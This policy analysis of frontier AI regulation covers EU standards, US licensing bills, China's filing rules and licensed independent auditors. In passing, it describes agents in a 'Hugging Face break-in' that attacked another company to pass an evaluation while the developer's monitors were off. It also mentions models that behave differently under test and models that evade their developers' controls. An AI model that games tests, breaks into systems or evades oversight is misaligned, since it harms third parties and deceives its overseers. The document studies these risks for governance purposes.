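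EU law gives some technical standards legal effect through a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that it meets the requirements. The EU's highest court has held that these "harmonised" standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them.

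### The delayed standards for the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring, and relies on harmonised standards for much of the detail. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

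| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| April and August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the original deadline and then an extended one |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures to speed up the work |
| July 2026 | An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first harmonised standard for the Act |
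| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, the need for consensus on an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that no international standard covered. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, it also found faults in how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

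The emergency measures assigned a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allow a standard to skip its final vote if the earlier public consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version. This disadvantages outsiders, because the consultation is their main chance to change the text. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, which closed in June 2026, according to iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

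The missing standards contributed to a delay in the law itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal text of the Digital Omnibus, cites their late preparation as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Parliament and the member states postponed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027. There was a fair argument for waiting, since companies would otherwise have had to meet broad duties without an agreed way to show compliance. But job applicants and others whom the duties protect must now wait longer for that protection because private committees missed their deadlines. The Commission can write substitute specifications itself, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to do so at that stage.

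None of this work covers the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. It relies instead on a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as people losing control of a model or using it for cyberattacks.

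Much of the code concerns management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment to decide who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The people assigned these roles must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Clear duties like these might have helped OpenAI act on its early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

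Signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can do that. The code's legal weight comes from the Act. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

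### American work on agents

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, writes voluntary guidance. In February 2026 it launched a programme on AI agents that covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). CAISI also asked the public how to secure agents, and NIST sought comments on a paper about identifying them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists both security and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among its aims, and the second aim could lead the programme to favour whatever speeds adoption.

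Better identification could help a company trace a misbehaving agent to its operator. It would do less in a case like the Hugging Face incident, because an agent that breaks in through an unknown flaw doesn't need to show credentials. Standards for monitoring and containment would address that failure more directly. Two House members responded to the incident by announcing the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the bill calls for NIST guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor their actions. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a separate House draft would establish CAISI in statute and authorise $100m a year for 2027 to 2029. CAISI's guidelines and standards would remain voluntary.

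### Are standards worth having this early?

Slowness is a serious weakness when developers release new models every few months, but standards don't need to change with every model. Rules for keeping logs or reporting test results can last for years, and the tests themselves can go in a separate document that is easier to revise. A faster process usually gives some people less chance to object. AIUC-1 can change quickly because one company controls it, while JTC 21 is slow partly because many groups have a say.

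Evidence from older industries only partly supports critics who also call management standards a box-ticking exercise. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied American factories certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires outside audits. These factories cut their pollution more than comparable uncertified ones, unlike the early members of Responsible Care. Outside audits may explain the difference, though the comparison cannot prove it. In both cases researchers could check results against official emissions figures, but AI has no comparable public measure of harm.

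The objection that the science is immature is harder to answer. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, which is hard to meet for a property such as a model's willingness to deceive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good score may not predict how a model behaves later. The Hugging Face agents even attacked another company to get a passing score. A pass mark set too early could therefore favour models that are good at passing tests, whether or not they are safe.

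Defenders of standards reply that the other tools depend on them. A licensing authority needs grounds for refusal, a court needs some idea of reasonable care, and an insurer needs to know which safeguards to ask about. Without a standard, each would have to invent its own test or trust the developer's. This is a strong argument for shared test methods but a weaker one for a shared pass mark, because an error in the pass mark could affect every tool that relies on it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators and investors relied on credit ratings from the same few agencies, and when the ratings of mortgage securities proved wrong, many safeguards failed together. Standards that cover only test methods carry less of this risk, since regulators, courts and insurers could compare developers on the same evidence and still decide for themselves how much safety to demand.

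## Licensing and approval before release

Even with a shared test method, someone must decide whether a result is good enough. Under a licensing system, a public authority decides, and it can attach conditions to its approval.

### What a licence can cover

An authority can license the company, the training run, the finished model, a particular deployment or the user.

| What needs permission | What the authority checks | Parallel | What it could miss |
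|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Whether it has the staff, security and controls to handle dangerous models | An airline's operating certificate | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| Training run | Whether the planned model could be dangerous and whether protections are ready | A permit to build a nuclear reactor | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| Model | What the finished model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Approval of an aircraft design | Accidents during training and early testing |
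| Deployment | Whether the model is safe enough for a stated use or group of customers | Approval of a drug for one disease | Other uses, and use inside the company |
| User | Whether a person or organisation is fit to use a risky capability | A pilot's licence | Thieves, and accidents that involve no customer |

The choice of what to license matters because a licence for deployments or users would not have applied to the internal evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, whereas a company licence could have. Older industries often combine several licences. An airline, for example, needs its own certificate, aircraft of an approved design and licensed pilots.

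### One application from start to finish

Suppose the developer in the running example plans a new model and the law requires approval before release. The procedure below is hypothetical, but most licensing systems have some version of each step.

The developer first has to know whether the law applies to it. Many laws and bills set a threshold of training compute, the total number of calculations that go into a model, because a company can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation is

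C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold in several American laws and bills. Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods can make a small model as capable as last year's largest, so the authority needs some way to revise the threshold or to cover a model below it because of what the model can do.

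The developer then submits its evidence, which would include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and of attempts to defeat the safeguards, its measures for protecting the weights from theft, and a plan for handling incidents. The law should require every relevant result, because otherwise a company that runs 20 tests could submit only the ones that went well.

During the review, the authority's experts repeat some of the tests and add their own. They also need a version of the model without safeguards, since that is what a thief would have. A deadline protects the developer from endless delay, but the law has to specify what happens if the authority misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, would evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI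 could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, an understaffed agency would hold back safe models.

The authority may approve the model with conditions. It could require the developer to take the $50m precaution, limit the first release to selected customers and report serious incidents promptly. The developer's limited assets weaken liability but not these conditions. However, the authority has to know that the precaution exists and works.

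Monitoring continues after release because developers change their models often. A developer might only have to notify the authority of a small correction, but would need another review to add new tools or give the model more autonomy. If a serious flaw appears, the authority can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. This works while the model runs on the developer's own servers, but the developer can't take back weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

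### What makers of aircraft, drugs and reactors must prove

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design after the maker shows, through analysis, ground tests and test flights, that it meets detailed safety rules. On large passenger aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Because no maker can fly a billion hours to check, engineers measure how often parts fail and calculate how failures combine. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. This calculation is hard to apply to AI, because two copies of a model share the same flaws, so one may miss the other's mistakes.

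A drug maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is safe and effective for a stated use, normally through controlled trials in people. Since almost every drug has side effects, the agency weighs them against the benefit for that disease. A company must also submit its trial plan to the agency before first giving a new drug to people, and it may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Drug trials are informative because the patients in them resemble later patients, but AI models can behave differently in tests than in use, and customers keep finding new uses for them.

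Before licensing a reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must have "reasonable assurance" that the public will be adequately protected. The applicant analyses specific accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, and shows that the safety systems would contain them. It needs permission both to build and to run the plant, and the control-room operators need their own licences. Nuclear licensing is the closest parallel to licensing a training run, because the regulator acts before the hazard exists. However, a reactor applicant can rely on well-understood physics, while an AI developer cannot reliably predict a finished model's abilities from its training plan.

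In all three industries, the applicant bears the burden of proof, so a product stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. If the government had to prove danger instead, the same product would be released. An AI developer seeking approval could try to prove that its model is too weak to cause a given harm, or that its safeguards prevent that harm. As models improve, the first argument stops working and the developer has to rely on the safeguards.

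### When the test gets it wrong

Suppose developers submit 100 models for approval and 5 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones.

| | Blocked | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dangerous models | 4 | 1 |
| 95 safe models | 9.5 | 85.5 |

Only about 30% of the blocked models are dangerous, so most developers whose models fail have a fair complaint. Still, the test cuts the share of dangerous models on the market from 5% to about 1.2%.

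Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *H* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *L* the loss from blocking a safe one, including the benefits its users would have had. Compared with releasing everything, the test prevents 4*H* of harm and causes 9.5*L* of losses, so it is worthwhile if *H* is more than about 2.4 times *L*. A ban on all 100 models would also stop the remaining dangerous one but would block another 85.5 safe ones, so it does better than the test only if *H* is more than 85.5 times *L*.

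The next table assumes that blocking a safe model costs $500m and ignores the price of the test itself.

| Harm from each dangerous model | Total cost if all are released | Total cost with the test | Total cost of a ban | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $5bn | $5.75bn | $47.5bn | Release all |
| $10bn | $50bn | $14.75bn | $47.5bn | Test |
| $100bn | $500bn | $104.75bn | $47.5bn | Ban |

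Someone who wants no licensing and someone who wants a ban could therefore agree on how accurate the test is and disagree only because they expect very different amounts of harm.

The result also depends on how common dangerous models are and how many of them the test catches. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, *H* has to be more than 12 times *L* for the test to be worthwhile. If 5 in 100 are dangerous but the test catches only 40% of them, *H* has to be almost five times *L*. Quick appeals make *L* much smaller, because a safe model that passes a second test two months later loses only two months of use.

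Drug regulation shows that approving a harmful product and blocking a useful one can both be serious errors. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, while the drug caused thousands of birth defects elsewhere. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and he found little sign that the remaining ones were better. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused, since other countries also saw fewer new drugs.

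Officials have some reason to refuse too often, because the victims of a bad approval are easier to identify than the people a refused drug would have helped. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries about this in medicine. He attributes the seven or eight years that a drug typically spends in the regulatory process partly to pessimistic assumptions, and wants faster approval of drugs that AI helps to discover. For frontier models themselves, he wants regulation closer to that of aircraft.

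### American proposals, from strictest to mildest

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal on 23 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the bill, proposes a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has clear rules and a way to review models. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. People who evade the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

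The ban's scope depends heavily on how it defines the systems it covers. In the summary, it covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily do so after modification. The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Models already match people at many tasks, so the summary's broader wording might ban some existing products. The summary also gives no end date for the pause, and a new department could take years to write its rules.

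In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His "early outline" of 30 November would still regulate more of a company's work than any of the milder proposals. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety.

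InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the outline's risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, and that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the compulsory tests. Under certain conditions, the authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using an advanced new model to improve future ones. Federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that complied could still be liable for harm.

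Amodei's June plan would regulate AI models at deployment. Third parties would have to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protection against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that the plan goes further than President Trump's executive order on AI because the tests would be compulsory. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which The Decoder describes, turned the plan into more detailed obligations for developers.

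Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including code and model weights. Those that deployed a model without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1m a day. The bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly. The department would use the results to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing.

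Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October 2026, would make it hardest to stop a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt it.

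This is closer to an emergency brake than a licence, since a developer may release a model unless a judge intervenes. The word "imminent" may matter more than the casualty figure. In the running example, the model could do 100 times the threshold damage, but its chance of doing so is 0.2% a year. A judge might well decide that the harm is not imminent, even though the expected harm is $200m a year. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the recent incidents caused deaths or damage on the scale of the draft's thresholds, so the government would have to argue from what an incident revealed about future danger.

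Anthropic said the draft represents the proposals in its framework, but as reported, it drops automated research as a ground for blocking a model and sets a much higher threshold than "unacceptable" risk. It would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts the company's June statement that states should keep their authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic could reply that its bill would be such a law, but that is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later outline, which leaves states free to go further.

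Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt dangerous deployments. He became much more critical after the November outline. According to Common Dreams, he complained that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it included none of what Amodei's new essay recommends. He wants Congress to write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

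### Prospects after the November elections

Congress had passed none of these proposals by the start of December 2026, and unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Sponsors can reintroduce them under friendlier leaders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also reports plans to rework the FRONTIER Act and a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it could reduce their authority.

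Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that Democrats could push a bill through but that the White House might not welcome it. Democrats will probably need Republican help even to get a bill that far, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Hawley's bill suggests that some Republicans may cooperate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. That draft would override state AI laws, a step many Democrats oppose. The Sanders-Casar bill still looks unlikely to pass, though Casar renewed his call for it on 30 November.

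### Rules in force in China and the EU

China already requires something close to a licence for many public AI services. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file their generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provincial office reviews the application first, followed by the national office. The procedure is formally a filing, but companies wait for the regulator's acceptance before they launch. The administration had listed 302 services by the end of 2024. Companies that build on a model already on the list can often use a simpler local registration.

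Official Chinese guidance from February 2024 sets numerical pass marks. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Most of the risks the guidance lists concern content, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass and still be good at finding software flaws. The rules also leave out models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China.

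In the EU, a developer can release a general-purpose model without asking permission, but the European Commission can act afterwards. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

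The EU system does not make developers wait for approval before release, so a slow authority does not delay safe models. However, dangerous models also reach the public before the authority can act. Withdrawing a model quickly may limit the damage, unless its weights are already public.

### The arguments over licensing

Start-ups fear that licences would protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that large developers would write the rules and "close the club behind them" (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). A $20m review would add 1% to the cost of a $2bn model but 20% to that of a $100m one. A compute threshold exempts most start-ups, including those that build products on someone else's model, but not a small company that wants to train its own frontier model. To help such companies, the government might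 have to subsidise the first reviews or base fees on revenue.

Le Pogam also asks who would keep the officials honest. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why that question matters. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. A House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. The FAA's power to withdraw approval let it limit the harm from a bad review, but it used that power only after the crashes, when it grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

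An authority may also use its power for political ends. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. The June export controls on two of its models lasted nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The draft bill would make such actions harder by requiring a judge's approval. That requirement would also slow the response to a real emergency, and Anthropic, which would be subject to the law, would benefit from strict limits on the government's power to block models. It might be fairer to let an agency suspend a model for a few days on its own and require a judge to approve anything longer.

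Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that the tests are too weak to support any licence. Nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, they say, so companies would continue as before with an official "stamp of approval". The arithmetic above suggests that an imperfect test can still be worth having. But it assumes that approval changes nothing else, and approval could do harm if it made customers less careful or protected the developer in court. Amodei's outline deals with part of this problem by keeping companies liable even when they follow the rules. An authority can also rely less on test scores by inspecting the company's security and monitoring directly.

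Review before release is more important for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because it is the last chance to stop them. It is also less effective, since a model published abroad is available everywhere. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. If so, refusing to approve an American model might delay a dangerous capability by less than a year. That could be enough time to fix vulnerable software, but probably not to prepare hospitals for a new biological threat. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Sanders wants an agreement with China like the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Export controls may lengthen the delay, but only an agreement would give China a reason to stop a model of its own.

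A release licence also doesn't cover dangerous work inside the company. It might encourage a developer to keep its best model for internal use, where there are fewer checks. Anthropic says Claude already writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, so internal use is substantial. Amodei's waiting period is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version with an exemption for safety research. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objects that even 60 to 90 days would let progress accelerate dramatically.

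Requiring a wait before a developer uses a model for AI research would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either. To prevent it, a rule would have had to require permission, or at least approved containment, before the evaluation began. Such a rule would involve the authority in a company's most secret work and could delay safety tests as well as other work. Applying the FDA's 30-day rule for drug trials to risky AI experiments would reduce the delay.

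## Licensed independent auditors

A licensing authority needs people who can test frontier models, and developers can usually pay them more than a government can. One compromise is for the government to license private verifiers, who assess the developers. Officials then have to judge a few verifiers rather than every new model, but they still need enough expertise to tell a strict verifier from a lenient one.

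### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome. Every developer the law covers must choose a private regulator, buy its oversight and follow its rules. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any private regulator that fails to achieve the outcome.

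Competition should give private regulators a reason to find cheaper and more accurate tests, and they can change their methods without waiting for a legislature. They could also compete by being lenient, because many developers would prefer a regulator that is easy to satisfy. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of regulators losing their licences to prevent that.

The threat works best when the government can measure the outcome. Cars crash often enough to show which regulator's clients are safer, but AI catastrophes would be too rare. Suppose a strict verifier keeps each of five developers at the 0.1% yearly risk from the running example, while a lax one leaves each of five others at 0.2%. The chance of no catastrophe over ten years is about 95% for the strict verifier's developers and about 90% for the lax one's. The government could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record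 about which verifier was strict. Officials would need other evidence, such as smaller incidents and whether a second team gets the same test results.

### The FRONTIER Act

The House *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring a version of this scheme into federal law. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on bigger companies. The revenue and spending figures below are totals for the previous 36 months.

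| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50m and at least $1bn spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
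| Very large | Revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn spent on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for ongoing assessment |

Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers above it in the table. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would run the system and could raise the thresholds, but only Congress could lower them to cover smaller models that had become dangerous.

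In the annual audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. A company could pass that audit by following a weak framework, so the IVO separately judges whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally.

The bill's standard for safeguards is surprisingly lenient, because it accepts them if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the running example, the expected harm is $200m a year without the $50m precaution. If the model brings $1bn a year in benefits, it passes with or without the precaution, even though the precaution would prevent twice as much harm as it costs. A better test would be whether any further precaution is worth its cost. The under secretary could move partway toward that test by setting minimum requirements for frameworks.

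To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how its methods will keep up with changes in the technology. It then reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any weakness, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether the answer is adequate. Redacted reports become public.

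The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if it loses its independence, its methods become obsolete or a model it verified is found to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the IVO can defend itself by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This rewards IVOs for reporting weaknesses, but it also gives them a reason to list every conceivable problem, much as doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves. Revocation is especially important because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

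If an IVO decides that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. The developer can demand a hearing within the department, but it can't go to court before a final order except on constitutional claims. The government could therefore act faster than under Anthropic's draft bill, but a mistaken or politically motivated order could also do damage for longer.

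The word "imminent" may be less of an obstacle under the FRONTIER Act than under Anthropic's draft. The Act sets much the same casualty and damage thresholds, but it requires only that the risk be foreseeable, material and "present or impending". On that wording, the risk has to exist now even if an accident is not close. A model with a 0.2% yearly chance of doing $100bn of harm might qualify if officials considered that chance material.

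A developer that refuses to hire an IVO or give it access can be fined up to $1m a day. The fine for defying an emergency order is up to $10m a day, and people who wilfully defy one could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill sets no specific fine for leaving a reported weakness unfixed, although regulations could require corrections in some circumstances. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix such weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

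The FRONTIER Act would probably have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because it treats "loss of control" as a reportable incident and covers internal use. An IVO with continuing access might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations. A rival bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, might not have applied, because the break-in began inside a test. That bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

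### State laws and the bill's prospects

The July text would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill, the clause targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it.

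Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By the start of December the House had not passed it. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force, but ten days later she had not published the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing, which would also set a federal minimum.

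The override matters most for Illinois, New York and California, and California has done the most to build a system of licensed auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for certifying IVOs, which assess AI systems for safety. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The state might want both kinds of auditor because their roles could differ. Under an earlier version of SB 813, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, ordinary auditors would have checked compliance with the law, while IVOs could also have judged whether a system substantially exceeded the legal minimum.

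On 18 September Newsom sped up the implementation of both laws with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). State officials must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In the order, Newsom also asked officials and outside experts whether frontier developers should have to host an IVO on site.

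The resulting report came out in November, and Hadfield was one of its four expert advisers. It recommends that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and the order would stay in force during judicial review unless a court suspended it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

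None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The FRONTIER Act could block much of that work if Congress passed it in its July form.

### When the client pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer choose and pay its own IVO. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the work continues. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, which quotes him, reports that the November recommendations call for the state to consider assigning auditors itself.

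Credit ratings show the harm that can result when companies choose and pay their own assessors. Investors once paid for ratings, but from about 1970 the agencies began to charge the companies whose debt they rated. A bank selling mortgage securities could consult several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. This was partly due to conflicts of interest, but the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning agencies to rate securities, but the commission never adopted one.

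The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO more reason to resist the pressure to be lenient when it has more clients. Suppose an IVO earns $5m a year in profit from each of five developers, and any developer that gets a bad report will switch to another IVO. An honest bad report then costs the IVO $5m a year. Leniency puts all $25m at risk, so honesty is more profitable if the chance of losing the licence for leniency is above one in five. An IVO with only one client loses the same $5m either way, so it would have no financial reason to be honest even if it were certain to lose its licence for leniency. This is a problem for frontier AI, where there are few developers to divide among IVOs.

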